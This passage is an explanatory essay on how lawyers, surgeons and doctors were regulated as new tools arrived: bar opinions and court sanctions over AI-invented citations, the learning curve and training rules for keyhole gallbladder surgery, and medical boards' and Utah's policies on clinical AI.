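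Florida acted unusually early. Florida Bar News' *Florida Lawyers on AI* reports that 80% of Florida Bar members surveyed in 2024 did not use generative AI in their practices. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms across the United States said they used it at work for at least one purpose. The two surveys asked different groups, but many Florida lawyers probably had a rule on generative AI before they started using it.

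The American Bar Association's ethics committee followed on 29 July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512, which is broader and addresses six duties. Muchman (2024), a committee member, called it "thoughtful guidance".

- Competence: a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do, and must check its output. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task.
- Confidentiality: before she puts a client's information into a tool that learns from its users, she needs the client's informed consent. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
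- Communication: she must tell a client who asks about AI, and must raise it herself if it affects the fee or an important decision in the case.
- Candour to the court: she must review the analysis and citations in anything she files, and correct errors.
- Supervision: partners must set clear policies and see that lawyers and staff have training.
- Fees: if she spends 15 minutes giving the tool its instructions, she may charge for those minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft. She may not charge for the hours she saved, or usually for learning to use the tool.

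### How much checking is enough

The sentence that has caused the most trouble is about competence. The committee wrote that a tool designed for legal practice, or used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has reason to rely on it from experience. Mississippi's bar copied the sentence word for word into Opinion 267 and added that lawyers should "trust but verify".

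The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) called this advice wrong. A lawyer whose research tool has never given her a fake case will become less careful, although the company may have changed the model since last week. The committee had called generative AI "a rapidly moving target". It had also cited a Stanford study in which legal research companies' AI tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, so being made for lawyers is a weak reason to trust a tool.

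Rodriguez describes a case that supports the criticism. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a California lawyer who had cited a non-existent case said in his defence that he had used Lexis+ AI, a product of one of the two main legal research companies. The judge said that good-faith use of a reputable tool "is no excuse", and fined him.

The committee can fairly defend its approach to court papers, because it covered them separately under the duty of candour and required lawyers to check everything they file. Its sliding scale makes more sense for work such as brainstorming, where a bad idea wastes a few minutes. If lawyers had to redo every task by hand to check the tool's work, they would have no reason to use it.

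The scale is harder to defend for contracts. The committee suggested that a lawyer with a large set to summarise could test the tool on a smaller subset and, if the summaries were accurate, might not need to review the rest by hand. Suppose she has 1,000 contracts, reads 50 chosen at random and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be nearly 6%, because at that rate she would have about a 5% chance of drawing 50 clean ones:

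0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

As many as 58 of the 1,000 summaries could then be wrong. That many errors might be tolerable when sorting old leases but disastrous if one missed clause could stop a merger. The magazine complains that the committee omitted matters such as the stakes, whether the sample is representative and whether the tool has changed since the test. Andrew Peck's order on predictive coding had been more exact about sampling.

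Citations are a much easier case. Checking whether a decision exists takes about a minute, so trusting any tool to cite correctly saves little time.

### Orders to certify

Within a week of Schwartz's admission, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring everyone who appeared before him to file a certificate. It had to state either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Other judges issued their own standing orders, some of which required only disclosure of AI use.

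The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for all its cases in November 2023. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed it, largely because the rules already made them responsible for what they filed. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and reminded lawyers that they could not blame AI for their mistakes.

The objection is reasonable, because LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true, and a second signature might not have made him read the cases. But a certificate might prompt a careless lawyer to check the citations if the lawyer, unlike LoDuca, knew that AI had drafted the text. BMJ Group, which asked about AI use on a compulsory form, received far more declarations than other journals did through written policies. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whom Rodriguez cites, argues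 that disclosure orders complement sanctions, because judges can impose sanctions only after the damage is done.

Certificate requirements can also cover people without a lawyer, as Starr's order and the Fifth Circuit's proposal both did, whereas bar associations' opinions apply only to lawyers. But lawyers who appear before many judges have to keep track of different orders, much as authors do with journals' disclosure policies.

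### What the fines did

Rodriguez collected federal cases, from *Mata* to late 2025, in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers over material invented by AI. He found over forty instances of sanctions. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Judges also ordered training, struck briefs, reported lawyers to their state bars and removed some from the case.

The larger sums came from orders to pay the other side's legal costs. An Oklahoma lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive, and eleven of his filings contained 28 false or misleading citations. The judge made the law firms on his side pay $23,495.90. In Florida, a lawyer who misused AI in four related cases had to pay $85,567.75. Such awards are rare because Rule 11 allows them only when the opponent files a motion for sanctions, and in most of these cases the judge raised the matter instead.

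Courts also disagree about how much fault a judge must find before sanctioning a lawyer without a motion. Most federal appeals courts ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have done the same. Three require conduct "akin to contempt", and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith.

The penalty for carelessly citing invented cases can depend on where a lawyer practises, which lawyers have reason to think unfair. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, gave his own lawyer three invented cases for a motion in New York. The lawyer thought a respected colleague had found them, and filed them unchecked. The judge found "extreme carelessness" but no bad faith, and imposed no sanction. In Louisiana, a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer who had also cited three fake cases.

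Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. He points to the growing number of cases and to judges' remarks, such as an Indiana judge's comment that earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". But lawyers' use of AI was growing too, so the number of cases could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful.

He wants the reasonable-lawyer standard to apply everywhere and judges to be able to award costs on their own initiative. Rule 11 gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a bad filing after her opponent serves a motion for sanctions. During that time the opponent cannot take the motion to the judge, and if the lawyer withdraws the filing, the opponent cannot recover the cost of exposing it. He would abolish this period for filings that contain material invented by AI.

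The first two changes would make penalties more consistent and more closely related to the harm. The third is riskier, because much of the harm in *Mata* came from lawyers who would not withdraw invented citations, and a lawyer who expects the same punishment whether or not she withdraws them has less reason to admit the error. Courts could still reward prompt withdrawal while making the lawyer pay her opponent's costs.

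Penalties have grown heavier. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit imposed steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations and misrepresentations in appeal briefs. In another case, a judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a morgue scandal because of the lawyer's past AI errors. A firm's precautions don't guarantee that its lawyers will avoid such errors. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, the lawyer's firm already had an AI policy and training.

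### Missing the other side's fakes

Judges have also begun to blame lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's invented cases, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations and quotations. It also found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side had apparently not noticed the fabrications before the court did. Two months later a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases, but did not penalize the lawyer because he had cited no fake cases himself.

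In a California dispute over a pet dog, Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter refusing her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, shared custody. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that the cases were fake, then cited both in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Torres appealed. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on invented cases, but held that Torres had lost the right to challenge the error because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

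Something similar had already happened in Georgia, where a trial judge signed a divorce order that the husband's lawyer had drafted using fake cases. Michael Wilner, a judge in California, admitted that a brief's fake authorities had at least intrigued him until he looked them up. Opposing lawyers are often the first people with both the motive and the knowledge to check, as Avianca's were.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it was "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations when their own papers are accurate. Checking also costs the innocent client money. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, thinks lawyers owe their clients a careful reading of the cases against them anyway. Her argument is persuasive for a basic search, which is cheap and gives a lawyer an easy way to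 win the point if it turns up a fake case. But Torres's lawyer had put the fakes into a court order herself, which is much worse than overlooking them.

### Why the count fell in 2026

The main record of these cases is a database that Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began in April 2025. It collects court decisions worldwide in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented. By late November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

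The last figure is the least reliable. It covers about seven or eight weeks, a pace of 200 to 230 for the full quarter, but he may find more decisions from those weeks later. The 19% fall between the first and third quarters is better evidence. It probably reflects filings from the spring and earlier, because judges usually decide months after the filing.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. Rodriguez cites a Stanford study from early 2024 in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 88% of specific legal questions. Rodriguez also cited reports from 2025 that newer models made more errors, but the 2026 count does not fit that trend. Lawyers still use AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the students law firms hire for the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year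 earlier. If AI use also grew among other groups, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases fell faster than the count.

Sanctions may have helped, but they can explain only part of the fall. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve lawyers. A judge can fine a self-represented person under Rule 11, but that person has no licence to lose and is unlikely to read ethics opinions. If bar rules and professional penalties were the main cause, lawyers' cases should therefore have fallen faster than those of people without lawyers. The published quarterly counts combine the two groups, so they can't show whether this happened. Even a faster fall among lawyers would not prove that the rules and penalties caused it, since lawyers can also afford better research tools.

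Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that developers can use to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. A writer who catches a fake citation this way before filing keeps a case out of Charlotin's database, while an opponent who catches one afterwards can add a case. If courts and opponents are catching more of the fakes that people file, the true number has fallen further than Charlotin's count. The effect of citation checkers is hard to separate from that of better models, because people can now connect AI assistants directly to the same collection.

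The count could also have fallen because mistakes have become harder to see. Hicks cites research in which the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points against the client, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Citation checkers don't catch needless concessions, and judges may never notice them. Judges may also have grown tired of writing about fake cases, in which case fewer would appear in the database even if filings had not changed.

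Better models and tools are still most likely the main cause, since they affect both lawyers and self-represented people. Charlotin does not think there were ever that many cases, "all things considered". His total is small compared with the number of filings courts receive, but it includes only invented citations that somebody noticed and a judge mentioned in a decision.

### The second round of rules

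Bar associations and legislators are still writing rules as the original problem shrinks. On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's governing body approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The document is 96 pages long, but the guidelines fill only about eleven, and most of the rest is commentary.

The association arranged its guidelines by duties that lawyers already had, such as competence, fees and candour to the court. It also wrote separate guidelines on AI that records and summarises conversations, and on systems with authority to act. It recommends periodic updates, in line with Collingridge's argument. The New York City Bar Association, a separate organisation, has called for model rules, which would bind lawyers if the courts adopted them.

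California has gone further and passed a law, Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). Lawyers may use generative AI for assistance but may not delegate the practice of law to it. They must keep confidential and other non-public information out of it, take reasonable steps to verify what it produces and try to correct its errors. They may not file a paper containing a citation they have not personally verified.

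The law firm Holland & Knight notes that this last duty covers every citation, including those from a junior colleague, a research service or an old brief. California therefore regulates the fault rather than the tool, as journals do when they check references against databases. The duty also leaves little room for the excuse that worked for Cohen's lawyer, who trusted a colleague. The law covers lawyers, judges and arbitrators, but not the self-represented people who account for most invented citations. A lawyer who personally verifies a citation may also still not read the case closely enough to see that it does not support her point.

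Florida's bar has moved on to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under a proposed advisory opinion described in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026), agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

Opinion 24-1 assumed that a lawyer would see the AI's work before anyone else did, but an agent may remove that step. In the drafters' example, a lawyer asks an agent to manage her calendar. The agent could set other agents to read her e-mail, record meetings, notify the people she is due to meet and draft agendas, and each of those tasks could breach a client's confidence before she looked at anything. Under the proposal, clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program and when an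 agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer, and lawyers should warn them that attorney-client privilege may not protect their own chats with an outside company's AI.

A ban on negotiation by agents will be hard to enforce because settlement talks mostly take place by e-mail and telephone, without a judge present. The bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the proposal in the week of 7 December, and the board of governors would probably take a final vote in the spring.

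## Surgeons and keyhole gallbladder surgery

Around 1990, American hospitals let thousands of surgeons start removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery, a method that many of them had learned in a weekend. A new operation ought to be fairly easier to control than a lawyer's use of software to negotiate by e-mail, which a judge may never know about, because a surgeon needs a hospital's operating theatre, nurses and permission.

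The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. Between 10% and 15% of American adults have stones in it, and if the stones cause pain, surgeons usually take out the whole organ. For about a century they did this through a cut three to six inches long. The keyhole operation is called laparoscopic cholecystectomy. The surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide, inserts a camera and long instruments through a few half-inch cuts, and works while watching a screen. She cuts the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, then frees the gallbladder from the liver and pulls it out through one of the cuts.

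Patients had good reason to want keyhole surgery. They went home in a day or two and recovered in one to two weeks, compared with about five days in hospital and three to six weeks of recovery after the older operation, according to *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1992) by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

### A rush to learn

French surgeons first performed the operation in 1987 and Americans in 1988. Tang (2020), in *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”*, says the rush to adopt it began at a surgical conference in Kentucky in April 1989, where Jacques Périssat, a French surgeon, showed a video of the operation in the trade exhibition. He remembered his audience saying, "We must do that tomorrow!" He turned down their requests for lessons because he thought they first needed long general training in keyhole methods.

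Other surgeons were happy to teach. Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen ran two-day courses in Nashville for $3,000, with lectures and practice on pigs, and by February 1990 Reddick claimed to have trained more than 500 surgeons. U.S. Surgical, an instrument maker, offered to support 90 courses in 18 months at a centre Reddick helped set up, in return for exclusive use of some of its products. The videos made the operation look easier than it was. Olsen told Tang that for every early surgical clip that closed properly, four or five went "shooting across the abdomen", and that he and his colleagues had edited those out.

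Surgeons who were slow to adopt keyhole gallbladder surgery lost patients. Some people in pain put off surgery until the new method reached their town, and others travelled to another state for it. The first surgeon in a community to offer it "gets all the gallbladders for a while", as one person told the *Wall Street Journal*. *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995) reports that 81% of surgeons in a national survey had adopted the operation by early 1992. In September 1992, NIH estimated that more than 15,000 surgeons had some training in it and that they were using it for about 80% of gallbladder removals.

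Controlled trials could not keep up with the spread of keyhole gallbladder surgery. A surgeon's results depend on skill, so a trial that started at once would have tested beginners. A trial that waited until surgeons were competent would have had to ask patients to accept a large cut when most people believed small ones were better. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma. A group in Cologne planned a randomised trial but had to run an observational study instead. The twin brothers Alan and Jeffrey Barkun were able to run a randomised trial at McGill University in Montreal, partly by adding the operation to a trial they were already planning for another gallstone treatment.

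### Cutting the wrong duct

The main danger is that the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. She sees a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle and cannot feel the tissue with her fingers. If the duct is cut, the patient may need major surgery to reconnect the liver to the gut, and scarring can narrow the duct months or years later.

*The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a review, puts the rate of bile duct injury at under 0.2% for the older operation and 0.5% to 1.5% for early keyhole surgery. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), a survey of American hospitals covering 77,604 keyhole operations, found a rate of 0.6%. Surgeons in the United States removed about 600,000 gallbladders in 1991. If they used keyhole surgery for 80% of them and injured 0.5% of those patients instead of 0.2%, they caused about 1,400 extra injuries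 that year.

These figures are probably too low, because hospitals with bad results had little reason to publish them. NIH noticed that major medical centres were reporting few injuries of their own while treating more and more patients injured at other hospitals.

The keyhole operation was still a good one. In an early register of 1,518 cases kept by the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of surgeons in the American South, 5.1% of patients had a complication, compared with 6% to 21% in three studies of the older operation. The NIH panel considered the risk to the bile duct low enough to justify the new method. Stopping the operation would therefore have harmed most patients, but the question remains whether surgeons could have learned it more safely.

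### The first fifty operations

The best-known evidence about how surgeons learn the operation comes from the Southern Surgeons Club. *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) covers 55 surgeons who performed 8,839 operations. Thirteen of them injured a total of 15 bile ducts. Ninety percent of the injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 operations, which made up less than a fifth of all the operations. A statistical model estimated the risk of injury at 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth. Experience was the only factor tested that predicted injuries.

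Suppose a surgeon performs 50 operations and her risk falls by the same proportion each time, about 4.6%. The number of injuries to expect is the sum of the 50 risks:

0.0170 + 0.0162 + 0.0155 + … + 0.0017 ≈ 0.335

The estimate is one injury for every three surgeons. Since a few surgeons would injure more than one patient, about 29% would injure at least one. This is slightly higher than the 24% of surgeons in the study who did so over all their operations. If surgeons started with the skill they have at their fiftieth operation, the expected number of injuries would be 0.085 per surgeon. Inexperience therefore accounts for three-quarters of the expected injuries, and 15,000 surgeons learning this way would cause well over 3,000 injuries that experienced surgeons would have avoided.

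The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the model is based on only 15 injuries, but the general pattern appears elsewhere. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, cite a Belgian survey in which surgeons injured the duct in 1.3% of operations when they had done fewer than 50 and in 0.35% afterwards.

No single surgeon could have noticed this from her own results. Even on her first operation, she had a better than 98% chance of leaving the bile duct unharmed, so most beginners had good reason to think their weekend course had been enough.

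### Rules after the rush

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) issued guidelines in May 1990 on granting privileges, a hospital's permission to perform a given operation. It said surgeons should have hands-on training and should have watched an experienced colleague operate, but only that supervision of their first cases "may be desirable". The society had no power over hospitals, and early adopters were already performing keyhole gallbladder surgery. Among surgeons who took it up by March 1990, 35% had never assisted at the operation before doing their own, and 58% did their first without a more experienced surgeon beside them.

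New York State was the first to make supervision compulsory. Its hospitals had reported 128 incidents since the autumn of 1990, including six deaths. One surgeon, who had learned the method at a one-day seminar, punctured a 66-year-old woman's aorta, and she bled to death. On 12 June 1992 the state health department told hospitals to grant privileges only to surgeons who had assisted at five operations and then performed ten under supervision. In *Teaching and credentialing*, Hulka and Levy believed this was the first time an American state had imposed training rules on surgeons.

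Three months later the NIH panel called for strict guidelines on training, competence and monitoring. SAGES's *Guidelines for granting of privileges for laparoscopic (peritoneoscopic) general surgery* (1993), which the society's board approved in October 1992, was much less vague than earlier guidance. Under the guidelines, surgeons should already have privileges for the comparable open operation, so that they could switch to it at once if something went wrong. They should also have assisted at keyhole operations and operated under an experienced surgeon's supervision.

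On the curve above, New York's ten supervised operations cover about 40% of the injuries expected in a surgeon's first 50. At the eleventh operation, when the surgeon could operate alone, the risk would still be about 1.1%, six times the risk at the fiftieth. Assisting at five operations first may have lowered it somewhat. The state chose a number that surgeons could reach in a few months, but it would have needed to require about 30 supervised operations to cover most of the expected injuries.

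The rule also came late for most of the people it might have helped. If 15,000 surgeons shared 480,000 keyhole operations a year, each performed about 32 on average, enough to get through the worst of the learning curve. Many had done so by June 1992, and patients had been harmed in the process.

An examination became compulsory only much later. SAGES developed Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, which combines a written test with timed tasks, such as cutting and knot-tying, inside a box fitted with a camera. Since about 2010 the American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, has required new general surgeons to pass it.

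### Why injuries became rarer

Surgeons' growing experience probably did the most to reduce injuries. *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Schmidt, Ezer and Antal, 1997) reports 17 injuries in four and a half years at a Hungarian university clinic, where New York's rule did not apply. The overall rate was 0.68%, but it had fallen to 0.14% by the last period. The last figure represents three injuries at most, so its exact size means little, but the fall is consistent with a learning curve.

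Supervision helps too. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study that compared eight surgeons who began with ten supervised operations and eight who had only two observed training sessions. Over the next 21 months, the supervised group reported major complications in 0.5% of cases and the other group in 2%. The study had only 16 surgeons, who reported their own complications, so the true difference could be smaller. Even so, the study is the most direct evidence that a rule like New York's would protect patients if hospitals followed it. But Gibbs and Auerbach wrote that nobody knew how much the published guidelines influenced hospitals' decisions.

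Training during residency, the years a new doctor spends learning a specialty in hospital, removed much of the original problem. Residents typically came to perform more than 50 of these operations before they qualified, with a senior surgeon at hand, so they made their riskiest attempts under supervision. No state had to order this training, because teaching hospitals had to teach the operation once it became standard.

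Sources disagree about whether the rate of bile duct injury in keyhole surgery ever fell to that of open surgery. Richardson and Hunter (2000), in *Damage to the Biliary Tree as a Result of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the keyhole rate at 0.2% and thought that even skilled keyhole surgeons injured ducts more often than surgeons had in open surgery. *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy*, a Czech study, cites a rate of 0.3% among 55,134 operations in Sweden and an American rate that stayed at 0.23% even as surgeons gained experience. The American figure counts only injuries that needed surgery. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study from Queensland, gives a range of 0.08% to 0.3% for recent large series and says that today's injuries may be more severe.

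The rate of bile duct injury therefore seems to have dropped during the 1990s to near the old rate for open surgery, and then largely stopped falling. Fletcher, Cortina and colleagues (2020) say in *Bile duct injuries* that it had not changed significantly in two decades. Comparing it with the rate for open surgery today would not settle whether keyhole surgery is as safe, because surgeons now tend to reserve open surgery for difficult cases.

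A plateau would be expected if inexperience caused only some of the injuries. The Czech study also cites a finding that surgeons with 200 or fewer gallbladder removals in the previous five years accounted for about 30% of bile duct injuries, and busier surgeons for the rest. According to Gibbs and Auerbach, analyses of these errors point to the difficulty of interpreting the picture on the screen, which experienced surgeons also face.

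The skills examination came too late to explain the fall in the 1990s. Its manual tasks test how well surgeons handle the instruments more than whether they recognise the right duct. Injuries are so rare that any effect on them would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.3% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 39,000 operations by surgeons who had passed the examination and as many by surgeons who had not taken it. Researchers can much more easily check whether people who score well also operate more skilfully, but that is a weaker test of the rule.

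### Who objected, and who could enforce

Few surgeons argued against training, but they disagreed about who should require it. The American College of Surgeons, the largest surgeons' organisation, left the decision to each hospital, though in its *Statement on Laparoscopic and Thoracoscopic Procedures* it urged hospitals to keep a register of every surgeon's experience. Hulka and Levy, writing about gynaecologists who used similar methods, say that medical organisations avoided judging individual surgeons for fear that those they rejected would sue.

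New York's intervention embarrassed surgeons more than it angered them. Frederick Greene, the new president of SAGES, called it a "wake-up call" and admitted that not all hospitals had adopted the society's guidelines. He accepted that some outside pressure was appropriate but warned that state and federal governments would take over the job if surgeons did not act. The stricter guidelines that followed in October were partly an attempt to keep surgeons in control of surgery, much as Abbott's account of professions would predict.

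A medical licence doesn't distinguish between operations, so hospitals, rather than state medical boards, largely decided who could perform keyhole gallbladder surgery. Under New York State's *Title 10 New York Codes Rules and Regulations Section 405* (2023), a hospital's medical staff must examine the credentials of every doctor who wants to join and reappraise each member at least every two years. A surgeon cannot operate without privileges, which are a hospital's permission to perform particular procedures there. Patients can also sue a hospital for letting an unqualified surgeon operate, and the trade article *minimize risk with lap credentialing* gives this risk as a reason to set written criteria. One hospital it mentions, Chestnut Hill, required newly certified doctors to perform their first 30 cases in the hospital.

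Hospitals could refuse surgeons permission to perform the operation, but they earned money by granting it. The committee that decided often included the surgeons who wanted to perform the operation, or their close colleagues. In one New York case, a hospital did not set qualifications for the operation until five months after a surgeon had injured a woman's bowel. Hospitals were well placed to control who operated but had a strong incentive to approve surgeons, so an order from the state probably mattered more than another set of recommendations.

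Each new technique can bring the problem back because skill transfers poorly. Most surgeons who took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux had already learned to remove gallbladders this way, yet they needed another 25 to 30 cases to become proficient. Surgeons have since begun using robotic instruments to remove gallbladders. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) reports that American use of the robotic method grew more than thirtyfold in about a decade, and that recent evidence suggests it causes more bile duct injuries than ordinary keyhole surgery. Some critics reply that the higher rate may apply only to surgeons who are still learning.

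## Medical boards and AI in the clinic

A hospital can keep a surgeon from using keyhole instruments until she has trained, but it has much less control over a doctor who uses her own phone to ask a chatbot about a patient.

Three kinds of organisation share control over AI in American medicine. State medical boards license and discipline doctors. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including some software that diagnoses or treats patients. Hospitals and clinics choose and buy most of the software. Chaudhry (2026), in *Advancing Medical Regulation*, reported that 74% of American doctors are now employees, so many of them will answer to a state board for tools that their employer chose.

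US doctors took up AI quickly. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, 38% said they used some form of it in their work in 2023 and 66% in 2024. In 2024, about a fifth used it for visit notes or billing codes, and 12% for help with a diagnosis. The overall share is probably higher now.

### The doctor stays responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises the boards and has no power over individual doctors. In April 2024 its members adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a report that applies doctors' existing duties to their use of AI, much as the bar associations' opinions did for lawyers. Its drafting committee expected rules on specific uses of AI to fail because regulators could not keep pace with the technology.

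The committee wrote that medical boards regulate doctors, not tools, so a doctor who uses AI is ultimately responsible for any harm that follows. The closer a tool comes to practising medicine, the more carefully a board should examine how the doctor uses it.

A doctor who uses AI must be able to explain her decision. If she follows the AI's recommendation without a reason of her own, she may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she rejects it, she should record why and be ready to defend her choice. The committee accepted that nobody can trace how some systems reach a conclusion, but it still expected a doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of the output and explain why acting on it or ignoring it met the standard of care.

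The committee also wanted doctors to take regular accredited courses on AI, to tell patients when and how they use it, and to get consent before applying it to a patient's care. Doctors must check any notes that software writes for them. Boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019 on inadequate records, so they could already discipline a doctor who signs an inaccurate note.

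The duty to explain may make it slightly riskier for doctors to use their own judgement, which the rule is meant to protect. Suppose a tool recommends antibiotics for a child with a cough, and the doctor thinks the child has a virus. If she prescribes them, the tool has probably supplied a reason she can adopt. If she doesn't, and the child develops pneumonia, the chart will show that she overruled the software.

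The FSMB committee asked hospitals to train doctors on the AI tools they buy and to show them performance reports, but a medical board cannot compel a hospital to do so. The AMA's policy, reprinted with a resolution called *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), would assign liability to whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. An organisation that forces doctors to use a tool would be liable if the requirement stopped them from avoiding harm. Doctors would not be liable for a tool's faults if they had no reason to suspect them.

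The two positions can coexist because courts decide who pays damages, while medical boards decide who may practise. But a doctor misled by her employer's software could win in court and still have to defend her licence.

### New Mexico's policy

In November 2024, the New Mexico Medical Board (2024) issued a policy based partly on the FSMB report, which it revised in August 2025. Under the policy, AI may support a doctor's reasoning but not replace it, and she remains responsible for any decision it influences. She must tell patients when she uses AI in their care and explain its role and limits. Penalties range from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence.

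The policy only "strongly encouraged" training, so it is softer on this than the FSMB report. It is also very broad, covering AI in "workflow management" as well as diagnosis, and its first example of AI is an e-mail spam filter. Nobody would expect a doctor to tell patients about a spam filter, but she has to decide for herself which uses of AI to disclose. Authors have the same difficulty with journals' rules on language editing.

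Disciplinary records don't reliably show whether doctors follow such a policy. Patients seldom know that software wrote a line of their chart or suggested their treatment, so they have little reason to complain about it. Even if a board acted, it would probably charge the doctor with poor record-keeping or substandard care, and its order might not mention AI. These cases are much harder to count than invented citations in court papers.

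Hospitals may notice misuse sooner than boards do. Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) reported that a California health system learned in September that an employee had put identifiable emergency department records into ChatGPT. The health system is notifying the patients.

England's health service can also act through the organisations that buy the tools. In April 2025 NHS England, which then ran the service, published guidance on software that drafts visit notes, which many clinicians were already using. Organisations had to assess the software's safety, and clinicians had to check the drafts. Products that summarise a consultation would generally need to be registered as medical devices. In June NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned that non-compliant products were still widely used. The guidance had therefore not yet changed what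 many clinicians did, though two months is a short time to replace software.

### Can a doctor catch the mistakes?

All these rules assume that a doctor who checks AI's work will notice its errors. Drafts from note-writing software are the easiest to check, because the doctor took part in the conversation that the software records. She corrects the draft and signs it. A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. One product cut note-writing time by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions and wrong pronouns.

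Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a doctor reading a draft has to remember what the patient said and notice that some of it is missing. Doctors who read quickly save the most time with the software, but they are also the most likely to miss something. Newer products may make fewer errors, which would help patients but would also give doctors less reason to read carefully.

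Advice is harder to check than notes, because the doctor may not know the right answer. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the score fell from 82% to 46%.

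In a trial also published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI model's predictions would help clinicians. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when they saw a sound AI model's predictions, and fell by about 11 when the model was deliberately biased. Showing them which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce that drop. This is a problem for the FSMB report, which depends on doctors being able to interpret why a tool gave its answer.

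The two experiments show that doctors catch only some of the errors in AI advice, and that beginners, who have the most to gain from the advice, may miss errors most often. They don't show that doctors do worse with AI overall, because both used far more bad advice than a good product would give and both predate today's models.

### Utah's automated refills

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. State and federal laws restrict prescribing to licensed professionals, but in 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. The office signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025, according to Open Minds, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. Utah's news release (2026) described the programme as the first in the country to let AI "legally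 participate in medical decision-making".

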